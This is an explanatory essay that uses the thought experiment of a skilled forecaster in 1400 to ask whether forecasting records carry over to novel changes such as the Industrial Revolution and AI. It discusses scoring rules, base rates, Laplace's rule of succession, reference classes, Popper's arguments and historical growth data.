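# Does skill at forecasting familiar events carry over to technological revolutions? The forecaster of 1400 and the forecasters of AI

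## The forecaster of 1400 and what forecasting skill means

The forecaster of 1400 is a thought experiment about the limits of forecasting skill. Someone alive in 1400 has an excellent record of predicting coups, wars and famines, and is asked to forecast the next four centuries. That period ends with the Industrial Revolution, the shift from an economy of farms and handicrafts to one of machines, coal and factories, which began in Britain in the later eighteenth century. The question is whether the forecaster's record would be any reason to trust the forecast. People who raise the example are usually thinking of a later revolution, in artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2011 researchers have identified forecasters with proven records on politics and economics, and some of them have gone on to give probabilities about AI. If skill at predicting coups would not have helped anyone foresee the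 steam engine, skill at predicting elections may not help with AI.

In 1400, a question about a coup was a *familiar question*, because coups had happened often enough for a forecaster to use their past frequency. A question about the first industrialisation was a *novel question*, one about a change with few or no precedents. The thought experiment concerns the *transfer of skill*, the degree to which people who score well on familiar questions also score well on novel ones.

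### Where the example comes from

The example appears in a comment on LessWrong, the main discussion site of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in reasoning well and, increasingly, in AI. The post above it, *What I expected from this site*, is a friendly complaint. Its author expected a site full of people who care about accuracy to display each user's prediction record next to the username, but found karma, a tally of other users' votes, which a person can raise by writing a lot.

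One commenter, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can), didn't want such a system. If the site wants discussion of near-term geopolitics, the commenter wrote, it should of course promote people with a record in that. But AGI doesn't exist yet, and the commenter wasn't sure that any existing record would carry over to it. For example, someone in 1400 who was "quite good at predicting the next coup or war or famine" would probably not have been "particularly good at predicting how the industrial revolution would go down". The commenter offered this as an intuition, followed by "Right?", and gave no evidence about 1400.

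The comment supports critics of forecasters less than it may seem to. The only person it names as a case of failed transfer is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks whose expectations about AGI the commenter finds unreasonable. LeCun is a *domain expert*, whom people consult for his knowledge of the subject and not for a forecasting record. So the original argument counts against trusting machine-learning researchers on AGI at least as much as it counts against trusting forecasters. The commenter was more cautious about forecasters, and wrote only that time would tell, mostly too late. The only evidence given was that skilled forecasters disagree sharply about AGI, so some of them must be wrong. That's true but shows little, because skilled forecasters also disagree about elections, and a good record is still useful there because it only has to provide an edge on average.

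A second commenter replied that nobody in 1760, let alone 1400, predicted the detailed impacts of industrialisation, but that some people did expect population and economic growth to rise, and Adam Smith had some insight into how power would shift. The commenter expected about the same for AI, which they called "not nothing."

The problem changes a good deal if the forecaster lives in 1760 instead of 1400, because the *horizon*, the time between a forecast and its settlement, shrinks from centuries to decades. Failure in 1400 would not show that a forecaster in 1760 was bound to fail, and it is far from obvious which date is the better stand-in for people forecasting AI now.

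The second commenter also saw a use for geopolitical forecasters. Much of what people want to know about AI concerns power, including whether few or many will hold it, how much of it humans will keep, and whether anyone can change the result. Some forecasters do seem to have a record on such questions. The older revolution also raised questions of more than one kind. A forecaster in 1400 had no precedent for machines multiplying output, but had plenty for a state growing much richer than its neighbours and then coercing them.

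### How forecasting skill is measured

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask questions with definite answers by definite dates, and each forecaster replies with a probability. Nobody could score a vague forecast such as "There may well be a coup". Over many questions, the organisers can check a forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely her probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, events to which she gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

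Calibration isn't enough, though. Suppose a forecaster in 1400 watches five Italian cities, and about one city in five has a coup each year. She gives each city a 20% chance of a coup, and one of the five has one. Her calibration is perfect, but she has shown no knowledge of any particular city. A rival who follows the local feuds gives 60% to the city where the coup happens and 10% to each of the others.

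The usual way to tell these two apart is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better. For the first forecaster, the four quiet cities contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each and the coup contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, for a total of 0.80, or 0.16 per question. For the rival, the quiet cities contribute 0.01 each and the coup 0.16, for a total of 0.20, or 0.04 per question. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

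Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), a column by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a study in which a human crowd's average score was 0.19 over 31 questions. Individual entrants in Alexander's own tournament barely did better than guessing 50% on every question, although the simple average of all their forecasts ranked at the 95th percentile.

A Brier score also depends heavily on the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares how far forecasters beat a guess of 50% on two kinds of question. Prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) beat it by 0.04 Brier points on sports, and the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting site, beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Sport may simply be unusually hard to predict, so these figures don't show that the professionals are three times as skilled as the bettors.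 We can judge skill from a score only by comparing it with other people's scores on the same questions, and only when there are enough questions to separate skill from luck. Both conditions are hard to meet in the thought experiment. Even if the forecaster of 1400 would have done badly on the Industrial Revolution, we would need to know how everyone else alive in 1400 would have done, and one event is too few to rule out luck.

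The forecasters with the best-known records come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. According to *Book Review* (2016), from Alexander's earlier blog Slate Star Codex, Tetlock first became famous for a study popularly summarized as showing that leading pundits predict no better than a chimp throwing darts. A small subset of the pundits did slightly better than chance. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, then ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock entered a team of about 2,800 volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and named its top sixty forecasters *superforecasters*.

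Slate Star Codex is puzzled that there seems to be little more to the definition. Sixty out of 2,800 is roughly the best 2%, so a superforecaster in the original sense is someone who finished near the top of a ranking. The ranking was based on questions about world events, most of them political or economic and settled within about a year, and nobody earned the title by predicting an industrial revolution. Others have nonetheless hoped to learn general lessons from the project. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calls its data important evidence about how to make accurate predictions. AI Impacts, the group that published the piece, exists to study the future of AI. Using the project's lessons for that purpose assumes that at least its methods carry over, even if its forecasters' skill does not.

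### Base rates and when to leave them

Using base rates is the method that matters most for the forecaster of 1400. A *base rate* is how often a type of event has happened in the past. In the Italian example it was 20%. A good forecaster starts from the base rate. Beck, a professional forecaster on the Metaculus staff, writes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that an experienced forecaster will bring it up almost before anything else.

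The advice exists because people left to themselves ignore base rates. Beck describes a 1973 experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants personality sketches. One group heard that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another heard that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants could correctly state the odds of each profession for a person drawn at random, but when they had a sketch to read, they judged by it and largely ignored the mix of professions. Beck reports that forecasters who use base rates tend to be more accurate, though the evidence is a correlation.

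To estimate a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to calculate it. For the chance of a civil war in the United States, the forecaster could count all civil wars, or only those in countries that resemble the United States. Beck quotes the logician John Venn, who described the difficulty in 1876. A narrower class fits the case better, but a class that is too narrow contains too few cases to give a reliable rate.

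A base rate is not always a probability in the strict sense. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having it. But suppose North Korea has tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of years. Beck would still start at 5%, though the chance of a test next year could be quite different, because a government decides whether to hold one.

Beck says forecasters should move far from the base rate when underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and gives the example of American inflation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annual inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, but in none of the most recent 30, so the base rate was anywhere from zero to about 20%, depending on the reference class. Zero is rarely a sensible forecast. A common correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with inflation above 5% and one without, which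 changes none in 30 to 1 in 32, or about 3%. Prices then surged. Beck, who at the time of writing ranked fifth on the all-time leaderboard of another forecasting site, admits that he stayed too close to the base rate and missed the surge.

This shock was modest compared with the Industrial Revolution. Beck could have found fifteen precedents by widening his reference class, whereas the forecaster of 1400 would have found no earlier industrialisation even if she had widened hers to all of recorded history.

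### Three claims in one example

People can take the thought experiment to support at least three different claims:

- **(a)** Nobody could have foreseen the Industrial Revolution.
- **(b)** The skilled forecaster would have done no better than other people.
- **(c)** The skilled forecaster would have done worse than other people, because her skill consisted in trusting base rates.

Claim (a) is about what anyone could have foreseen from the evidence of the time. One person who foresaw the change for good reasons, and not by luck, would refute it. Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as foreseeing the change. Someone could predict that output per person would rise many times over without predicting railways or factory towns. The second LessWrong commenter says no one could have foreseen the details but allows that some people saw part of the outline. Claim (a) also does not favor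 domain experts, because if no one can foresee a change of this kind, they can't either.

The original comment comes closest to (b), which puts the transfer of skill at about zero. This could be true even if (a) is false. Perhaps some people did see industrialisation coming, but they were no more likely than anyone else to be good at predicting coups. For AI, (b) would mean that a superforecaster's opinion deserves neither more nor less weight than any other well-informed person's.

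That requires (c), the claim that transfer is negative and a good record on familiar questions is a warning sign. Neither commenter claims this. It comes from adding the importance of base rates to the original example, and it assumes far more than either of the other two. It holds only if skilled forecasters keep relying on base rates after conditions have changed, and other people rely on them less and err less as a result. Beck's inflation miss is an example of relying on base rates for too long. But Beck also describes checking for changed conditions as part of good practice, so the skill can't consist only of trusting base rates.

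Claims (a) and (c) can both be true. Suppose that no one in 1400 had grounds for giving industrialisation by 1850 a probability above 5%, and that the skilled forecaster gave it 0.1%. Everyone would have failed to foresee it, but she would have done slightly worse than someone who gave it 5%, with a Brier score of about 1.00 against 0.90 (lower is better).

### Whose record counts on AI

The question matters now because proven forecasters and domain experts disagree about AI, and the people who have to act on their forecasts can't act on both. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), superforecasters put the chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2100 at an average of 0.4%, and they held to that figure after learning that domain experts put it higher. The superforecasters earned their record on other subjects. Most of the experts have no forecasting record, and although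 they know the subject, being good at building AI systems may not make them good at predicting how those systems will affect the world. Anyone who chooses between the two groups is therefore assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that forecasting skill does or does not carry over from familiar events to AI.

In the March 2024 Astral Codex Ten column, Alexander asked whether forecasting is a single general skill, or whether superforecasters are excellent at a certain type of near-term geopolitical event and fall back toward the average on other tasks. Besides the disagreement with the experts, he was prompted by knowing of at least ten superforecasters who were very worried about AI, which suggested to him that the group might have split into two camps instead of scattering around one answer. He asked whether other questions divide superforecasters in this way, what those questions have in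 common, and how often taking the median works on them. If superforecasters are only average on AI, claim (b) is right about AI. If their performance falls only part of the way to the average, their record still deserves some weight. Neither of Alexander's alternatives has superforecasters doing worse than average, so (c) would need a separate argument.

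## What reasoning alone can show about the argument

The comment about 1400 is very short and leaves most of its reasoning to the reader. As a case against relying on superforecasters, it runs roughly like this:

1. The forecaster of 1400 was much better than her contemporaries at predicting coups, wars and famines.
2. Her skill would not have made her forecast of the Industrial Revolution any better than theirs.
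3. AI resembles the Industrial Revolution in whatever made her skill useless.
4. Therefore, a good record on familiar questions is no reason to give someone's forecasts about AI extra weight.

The conclusion is claim (b) applied to AI, and it follows from the premises. Premise 1 is a stipulation, so it can't be disputed. Premise 2 compares the forecaster with other people, whose probabilities we can't infer from hers. It feels obvious because we picture her giving the Industrial Revolution a tiny probability and we know that it happened, but that may have been the right probability to give. Premise 3 is about AI, so no fact about 1400 can establish it.

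### How little a record reveals about rare changes

The arithmetic of scoring gives the argument some support. Suppose forecaster A averages a Brier score of 0.10 on 1,000 familiar questions and forecaster B averages 0.20, so A is much better. Both also forecast a revolution. A gives it 0%, B gives it 50%, and it happens. A scores 1, the worst score possible, and B scores 0.25. Over all 1,001 questions, A now averages about 0.101 and B about 0.200. It would take 134 such revolutions for B to overtake A.

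So a forecaster can have a superb record and still be completely unable to foresee revolutions. B may be no better at foreseeing them, since 50% could be the answer he gives when he has no idea.

The Brier score itself is part of the trouble. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) imagines two forecasters of an event that happens one time in ten, one who always gives it 0% and another who always gives it 25%. The first gets the better average score, 0.1 against 0.1125, even though the event he considers impossible keeps happening. Jewson thinks this is plainly the wrong result and wants meteorologists to stop using the score.

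That goes further than the example supports. A forecaster who said 10% would have beaten both, with a score of 0.09. The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Jewson's example does show that the penalty depends on the distance between the forecast and the true probability, and that near zero these distances are all small. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) works through the case of an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. Under the Brier score, a forecaster loses as much by overestimating that probability as by underestimating it by the same amount, even if the underestimate is a forecast of zero.

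B beats A on the main alternative, the *logarithmic score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores below zero. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), this score makes sense when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it.

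But few careful forecasters say 0%. Suppose A says 0.1% instead. Her logarithmic score on the revolution is then −6.9, against −0.7 for B. Suppose also that on familiar questions A puts 89% on the more likely outcome and is right 89% of the time, while B does the same with 72%. Their Brier scores are then roughly the ones we started with, and their average logarithmic scores are about −0.35 and −0.59. Including the revolution lowers A's average by less than 0.01 and B's by almost nothing. Switching to the logarithmic score therefore helps B only if A makes the elementary mistake of calling something impossible.

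A similar difficulty arises when forecasters predict a quantity, such as output per person in 1800, instead of a yes-or-no event. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) raises doubts about using any proper score to judge whether forecasters assign the right probabilities to extreme values, which are the ones that matter in a revolution.

All this is a reason not to treat a high ranking as proof of foresight about revolutions. But it doesn't establish premise 2, because if we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she has such foresight, we can't use that record to conclude that she lacks it.

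### Why a low forecast may have been reasonable

Suppose the forecaster of 1400 did give the Industrial Revolution a low probability. To call that a failure, we need some idea of what probability she should have given. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which Beck applied to a single year in the inflation example, can give a rough answer for longer periods.

After n years without an event, Laplace's rule gives the next year a chance of 1/(n+2), so the chance of another quiet year is (n+1)/(n+2). If that year is quiet, the chance that the following one is quiet too is (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. Multiply m of these fractions together and nearly everything cancels, leaving (n+1)/(n+m+1) as the chance of m quiet years in a row. The chance of at least one event in the next m years is the remainder:

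m / (n + m + 1)

By 1400, people had been farming for about 10,000 years without an industrial revolution. The thought experiment covers the next 400 years, and the formula gives a probability of 400/10,401, or about 3.8%, that one occurs in that time.

A forecaster who said 3.8% would have had a Brier score of about 0.92 when the revolution came, which looks very bad. But events with a 3.8% chance happen about one time in 26, so one such event can't show that the forecast was wrong, though it is some evidence against it. If the right probability had been 50%, the revolution would have been 13 times as likely to happen. A forecaster who said 50% in 1400 would therefore deserve some credit, if they had good reasons and weren't just lucky.

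Laplace's rule is crude, and its best-known weakness makes the estimate too high. Before any years have passed, n is zero and the rule gives the first year a 50% chance. Tom Davidson objects to this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on when AGI might arrive. He replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability* that the forecaster has to choose and defend. She also has to decide when to start counting, what counts as one trial, and how much weight her starting assumption gets against the years of failure.

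For 1400 the correction matters little. If the first year of farming had a chance of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2, the answer falls only from 3.8% to 3.5%, because 10,000 years without the event outweigh the starting assumption. The starting chance would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for the answer to fall to 2%. For AI the correction matters much more, because the record is so short. If the record runs from 1956, when the field got its name, to 2020, Laplace's rule gives AGI about a 32% chance in the following 30 years. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, that falls to about 16%.

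The more serious weakness may bias the estimate in the opposite direction, making it too low. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains that the framework treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. This assumption suits industrialisation badly if each generation inherits more tools and knowledge than the last, because the chance then rises over time and a long quiet past is weaker evidence that the chance is still low. Laplace's rule shows only that a low estimate in 1400 was not obviously foolish. Judging whether anyone could have detected a rising chance requires economic history and its models of growth.

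### How the reference class changes the answer

The 3.8% also depends on starting the count with farming. The forecaster of 1400 had no way of knowing when farming began, and if she was a European Christian she probably thought the world was about 6,000 years old. Here is the same calculation for different starting points:

| Where the count starts | Years without an industrial revolution | Chance in the next 400 years |
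|---|---|---|
| The first modern humans | about 300,000 | 0.1% |
| The first farmers | about 10,000 | 3.8% |
| The Creation, as many Europeans dated it | about 6,000 | 6.2% |
| The classical authors she could read | about 2,000 | 17% |

Every row uses the same formula, yet the highest answer is more than a hundred times the lowest. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes a 1949 passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this ambiguity.

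Forecasting from a reference class can go badly wrong with AI, as an argument on LessWrong shows. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw (2010) asked why so many people on the site expected a singularity, an upheaval that would follow the creation of superhuman AI. Taw classed this expectation with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Readers could either accept a very low probability, as taw did, or find a better reference class, or explain why base rates fail on this kind of question but their own predictions don't.

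Other classes were easy to find. One commenter proposed enormous changes in society, of which there have been many. Another proposed things people had said science would never do, such as building flying machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a leading voice on the dangers of AI, put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he also scored at zero. He called the exercise "Reference Class Tennis".

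The best objection to taw came from a commenter who pointed out that the method can be used to argue against every new technology. Before anyone succeeds, all past attempts have failed or there have been none, so the base rate is always zero. A forecaster who reasoned this way in 1400 would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution, and also printing, which reached Europe within a lifetime.

Taw replied that unusual things do happen but are extremely hard to predict reliably, even if they look inevitable afterwards. This is a much better position than assigning them a probability of 0%. Taw also said that the chance of something more extreme than anything on record depends on the size of the record, and that a small record requires a high chance. The table above shows the same effect.

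Another commenter, Larks, defended base rates with an example of their long-term success. People have repeatedly feared that a shortage of coal, food or oil would end economic growth. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth of 2–3% a year to continue. It's a good example, but it depends heavily on starting in 1800. A forecaster in 1780 who looked at earlier 20-year periods would have wrongly expected very little growth. Larks conceded that the Industrial Revolution was a better counterexample than the inventions other people had raised, but doubted that it was really one event.

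Yudkowsky's proposed test for trusting base rates this much is whether there are a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. Predicting when someone will finish their Christmas shopping passes, and so would predicting a coup in fifteenth-century Italy. Predicting the first industrialisation clearly fails. Commenters on an earlier post by taw, *contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, suggested using only the cases that belong to all the proposed classes. Those cases are more similar, but for the first industrialisation there are hardly any.

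So if forecasting skill consisted entirely of finding the right base rate, premise 2 would be close to true. But skilled forecasters also have methods for questions without a base rate. De Neufville, a superforecaster and professional forecaster for Metaculus, distinguishes familiar from novel questions in the same way as the thought experiment. For unprecedented events, he recommends working forward through a chain of causes, much as a pedestrian can tell that a car is about to hit him without knowing how often cars hit people. He also recommends comparisons with loosely similar events, as long as the forecaster relies less on the weaker ones.

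He doesn't claim this works well. Chains of causes branch quickly, and he thinks any realistic forecast of such an event should be highly uncertain. But a forecaster who followed this advice in 1400 would at least not have given a probability of 0%. This is a problem for claim (c), which holds only if skilled forecasters stick to base rates more than other people do.

### If skill carries over in part

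Premise 2 is that none of the forecaster's skill carried over, but skill can carry over in part. Let r be the correlation between people's skill on familiar questions and their skill on novel ones. At r = 1, the same people are best at both, by the same margins. At r = 0, knowing how good someone is at predicting coups doesn't help us estimate how good she is at predicting technological revolutions.

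Suppose a forecaster is 2 standard deviations above average on familiar questions, which puts her in about the top 2%, like the original superforecasters. If the relationship is roughly linear, we should expect her to be 2r standard deviations above average on novel questions, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*. With r = 0.5, she would be 1 standard deviation above average, or at about the 84th percentile. With r = 0.2, she would be at about the 66th percentile.

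Claim (b) means that r is zero, and claim (c) means that r is negative. If r is −0.2, we should expect her to be at about the 34th percentile. Under claim (a), r is undefined, because if nobody can foresee revolutions at all, people don't differ in skill at it.

The intuition about the forecaster of 1400 isn't precise enough to show that r is exactly zero. If r were 0.2, a top forecaster would understand novel questions better than a random contemporary about 61% of the time. Nobody could distinguish that from 50% by imagining one person and one revolution, so the intuition that she wouldn't have been "particularly good" fits r = 0.2 just as well as r = 0. The difference matters because at r = 0.2 her record still deserves some weight.

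Some habits of good forecasters, such as avoiding extreme probabilities without strong evidence, should help on any question, which is a reason to expect r to be above zero. But knowing the feuds of Italian families doesn't help with forecasting steam engines, so there is also reason to expect r to be well below 1. Reasoning alone won't give the value of r. Tournaments can measure how far skill on some familiar questions predicts skill on others, but measuring r requires many novel questions with known answers, and the same people forecasting both the familiar and the novel ones.

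### Whether anyone can predict an invention

Claim (a) would make r irrelevant, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove something close to it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his argument from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which he aimed mainly at Marxist predictions of the fall of capitalism. Popper argued that we cannot predict the course of history because the growth of knowledge influences it, and we cannot predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow. If we could predict future knowledge, he reasoned, we would already have it, and then it wouldn't be future knowledge.

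This is convincing about the design of an invention. A forecaster in 1400 who described a working steam engine in full would have been its inventor. But a forecast doesn't usually need the design. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Someone in 1400 could likewise have predicted that machines would one day do the work of many men, or have thought about what that would do to wages and to the balance of power between states. She could also have put a probability on it without any engineering; Laplace's rule, for example, gives 3.8%.

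A more basic objection, from Mises Wire, is that Popper's proof is circular. If future knowledge means whatever we don't yet know, then by definition we don't know it yet, but it doesn't follow that any such knowledge exists or that history depends on it. Similarly, students can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but it doesn't follow that their exam will include any such questions.

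The objection succeeds against the proof, but it gives little reason to think the forecaster of 1400 could have anticipated later knowledge. Mises Wire accepts that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge, and that the same will probably happen again. This argument from experience is enough to support claim (a), but it can't rule out predicting the broad outline of a change, because some past predictions of that kind were correct.

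Popper also had an argument about unique processes, which Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes. He says that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar won't help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Forecasters in 1400 likewise had only one world history to observe, and it contained no industrial revolution. This may be the best philosophical support for premise 2, since it explains why skill at observing everyday events would not help them predict such a change. But the argument applies only until the change has happened somewhere. Someone in 1830 forecasting Germany's industrialisation could look at Britain's.

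In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes nearly the opposite view to Popper on some questions about AI. He distinguishes what forecasters don't know from what nobody could know, such as the result of a match between two equally good teams. One of his examples is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He suggests that almost nothing about the answer might be left to chance, apart from accidents such as an asteroid strike. A supergenius who really understood AI would know whether progress would continue and whether AGI was within easy reach, and one who really understood economics would know whether cheap AI labour would replace human workers or make them more useful.

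This suggestion is about an ideal predictor, which no living person is. It also seems too optimistic about politics, since a few officials could decide to ban or subsidise the technology. But it weakens the idea that novelty itself makes a question unpredictable. A coup may depend on whether one guard falls asleep, while the effects of a general technology depend on millions of decisions, and many of the accidents could cancel out. The forecaster of 1400 would have done worse than an ideal predictor mainly because she didn't know about air pressure or where the coal was, which were already facts about the world even if nobody had discovered them.

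If Alexander is right, forecasters most need to understand how the technology works when they answer such questions. A record of forecasting elections doesn't measure that understanding, so r would be lower. It wouldn't be zero, since people who are good at judging evidence may also be good at judging which experts understand the technology.

### How 1400 differs from the present

Premise 3, that AI is like the Industrial Revolution in the relevant way, is weaker than premise 2. One reason is that we chose the Industrial Revolution because it happened. People in 1400 expected transformations of the world that haven't happened, including the Last Judgement and the discovery of an elixir of life, and we don't fault the forecaster for doubting those.

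Statisticians have studied the effect of this kind of selection. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that when the public checks forecasts only after a disaster, as it often does, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if no disaster comes, nobody evaluates the forecast, so the forecaster faces no penalty for exaggerating.

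Suppose people in 1400 had discussed 25 possible transformations, each with a 4% chance, and one of them happened. A forecaster who gave each one 4% would average a Brier score of about 0.04, and a prophet who gave each one 50% would do worse, averaging 0.25. The thought experiment includes only the transformation that happened, on which the prophet does better, scoring 0.25 to the forecaster's 0.92.

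Relying on memory makes the problem worse. In the 2010 LessWrong argument, taw said that nobody had really predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, apart from people who predicted it every year. A commenter replied that everyone they had known in intelligence work in the late 1980s gave the Soviet Union ten years at most. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this record, and the answer was "Probably not." The commenter then asked someone familiar with the field, who said that analysts claiming to have predicted the collapse had also made other wild predictions, including that the Soviet Union would overtake the West.

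The same selection affects how the example applies to AI. Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution assumes that AI will bring a change of that size, which is part of what superforecasters and domain experts disagree about. A sceptic could instead compare AI to a transformation that never came and conclude that a forecaster like the one of 1400 would be right to be unimpressed.

Nobody in 1400 would have asked whether an industrial revolution was coming, because asking requires some idea of output per head and of its growing for generations. In the thought experiment, the forecaster is given a question that only someone from the future could have written. People forecasting AI already have plenty of questions and only need to answer them, whereas the forecaster of 1400 would also have needed to think of the question. Alexander treats thinking of questions as a separate advantage of better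 forecasters, who might spot something like a coronavirus pandemic before anyone had thought to write a question about it. The argument may be right about changes that nobody is asking about now, and perhaps the true counterpart of the Industrial Revolution is one of them.

The forecaster of 1400 has to look four centuries ahead and can never revise her answer, whereas most forecasts about AI look decades ahead and forecasters can revise them every month. Suppose she lived long enough to update her forecast of 3.8%, or odds of about 1 to 25. If she learned something ten times as likely if an industrial revolution is coming as if it isn't, her odds would become 10 to 25, or about 29%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would take her to 80%. Someone who started at 1% would reach about 50% after the same two updates. When evidence arrives regularly, accuracy depends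 less on the starting forecast and more on the ability to recognise evidence, which forecasters do practise on familiar questions.

But they still have to recognise it as evidence. A forecaster who has spent years learning that dramatic news usually comes to nothing may discount the news that matters. If claim (c) is true of AI, this habit seems the most likely reason.

Finally, people today know that such revolutions can happen. That is a large advantage over the forecaster of 1400, but it doesn't produce a usable base rate. Laplace's rule, with past successes included, gives about a 2% chance of another revolution in the next 75 years if we count farming and industry as two in 12,000 years. If we start counting in 1700, the chance is about 34%, because there has been one revolution in 326 years. Both estimates are hard to justify, since the first depends on assuming that a revolution was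 as likely in a Stone Age year as in a modern one, and the second depends on starting the count just before the only success.

### Whether domain experts escape the argument

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that superforecasters deserve no extra weight on AI. People who raise the example often also want to trust domain experts instead, which requires the further premise that expert knowledge does carry over.

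It is hard to identify anyone in 1400 who was a domain expert on the Industrial Revolution. The nearest candidates were millwrights, miners and clockmakers, and there is no obvious reason to think they would have done better than the forecaster. They might have done worse, because a man who has built watermills all his life expects more watermills. If so, a version of claim (c) applies to domain experts too.

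The algebra for experts is the same as for forecasters. Let q be the correlation between knowledge of a subject and skill at forecasting novel questions about it. An expert who is 2 standard deviations above average in knowledge should be about 2q standard deviations above average at forecasting those questions, and we should prefer him to an equally outstanding forecaster only if q is larger than r. The thought experiment is about r, and a low r does not imply a high q.

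De Neufville describes two cases from the history of nuclear weapons that show what q might depend on. Before the first test in 1945, the bomb's designers considered whether the explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. Such temperatures had no precedent on Earth, so the designers had no useful base rate. They worked out from the physics that the reaction would lose too much energy to sustain itself, and they were right, although they admitted that they might have missed some more complicated process. Nine years later, at the Castle Bravo test, the designers assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. The other isotope reacted too, the yield was 2.5 times what they had expected, and fallout reached the people of the Marshall Islands.

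Only people who knew the physics could have made either forecast, so q was clearly well above zero. But these experts had equations for the process they were predicting, while nobody has equations for how a society responds to AI, and a machine-learning researcher's knowledge covers only part of that question. Expertise should help most on technical questions, such as whether a training method will keep working, and least on questions about what governments and companies will do, where the familiar skills of superforecasters are more likely to help.

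We don't have to choose between forecasters and experts. If knowledge and forecasting skill are unrelated in the population, a person who is 2 standard deviations above average in both should score about 2r + 2q standard deviations above average on novel questions. With r = 0.2 and q = 0.3, that is 1 standard deviation, compared with 0.4 for the forecaster who doesn't know the subject and 0.6 for the expert who has never practised forecasting.

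## What economic data could have shown before industrialisation

Claim (a) was that nobody could have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. We can test this claim by asking whether the forecaster of 1400 would have expected the revolution if she had a complete record of the world's population and output up to her own time, which nobody then had. We can also ask whether someone with the same record up to 1750 would have done any better.

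### The growth record

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, joined the estimates of earlier scholars into one series that runs from prehistory to 2019. Here are some of his figures, with world output in 1990 dollars and French output in 2011 dollars:

| Year | World population (millions) | World output per head | World output (billions) | French output per head |
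|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | $467 | $78 | $1,050 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | – |
| 1400 | 350 | $541 | $190 | $1,853 |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 | $1,748 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | $1,867 |
| 1870 | 1,276 | $884 | $1,128 | $3,086 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | $5,733 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | $38,911 |

The French column is the closest in the series to a record of real wages. From 1280, it draws on a study of wages and prices in sources such as the records of building work at Chartres Cathedral. French output per head was less than 1% higher in 1820 than in 1400, then tripled by 1913. Someone who tracked only living standards would have seen almost no net growth in the four centuries before 1820.

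Technology did improve in that time, but the improvement mostly went into feeding more people. The economic historian Brad DeLong writes in a course page for his Berkeley students, *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* (2026), that before 1500 better technology led to more people rather than better lives, a pattern named after Thomas Malthus. So our forecaster should look at population and total output, which did grow.

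### Extending the old growth rate

World output rose from $78.4 billion in the year 1 to $190 billion in 1400, a factor of 2.42, or about 0.063% a year. Another 500 years at that rate would multiply output by 1.37, so the forecast for 1900 is about $260 billion.

Roodman has no output figure for 1900, but he puts the population at 1,563 million, and interpolating between 1870 and 1913 gives output per head of about $1,300. Multiplying the two gives total output of about $2,040 billion, nearly eight times the forecast. The same method forecasts a population of 455 million and output per head of $570, both far too low.

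Forecasts from other starting points are also far too low. Growth since 1000 gives a forecast of about $340 billion. Growth since 1300 gives only $155 billion, because the Black Death reduced output in that century. Someone in the eighteenth century using growth from 1500 to 1700 would have forecast about $575 billion for 1900, less than a third of actual output.

Data on technology seem no more likely than data on output to have signalled industrialisation. DeLong (2026), in *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, estimates that technology grew 8% a century from 800 to 1600, compared with 2% a year today. Growth of 47% would take five centuries at the earlier rate and less than 20 years at today's.

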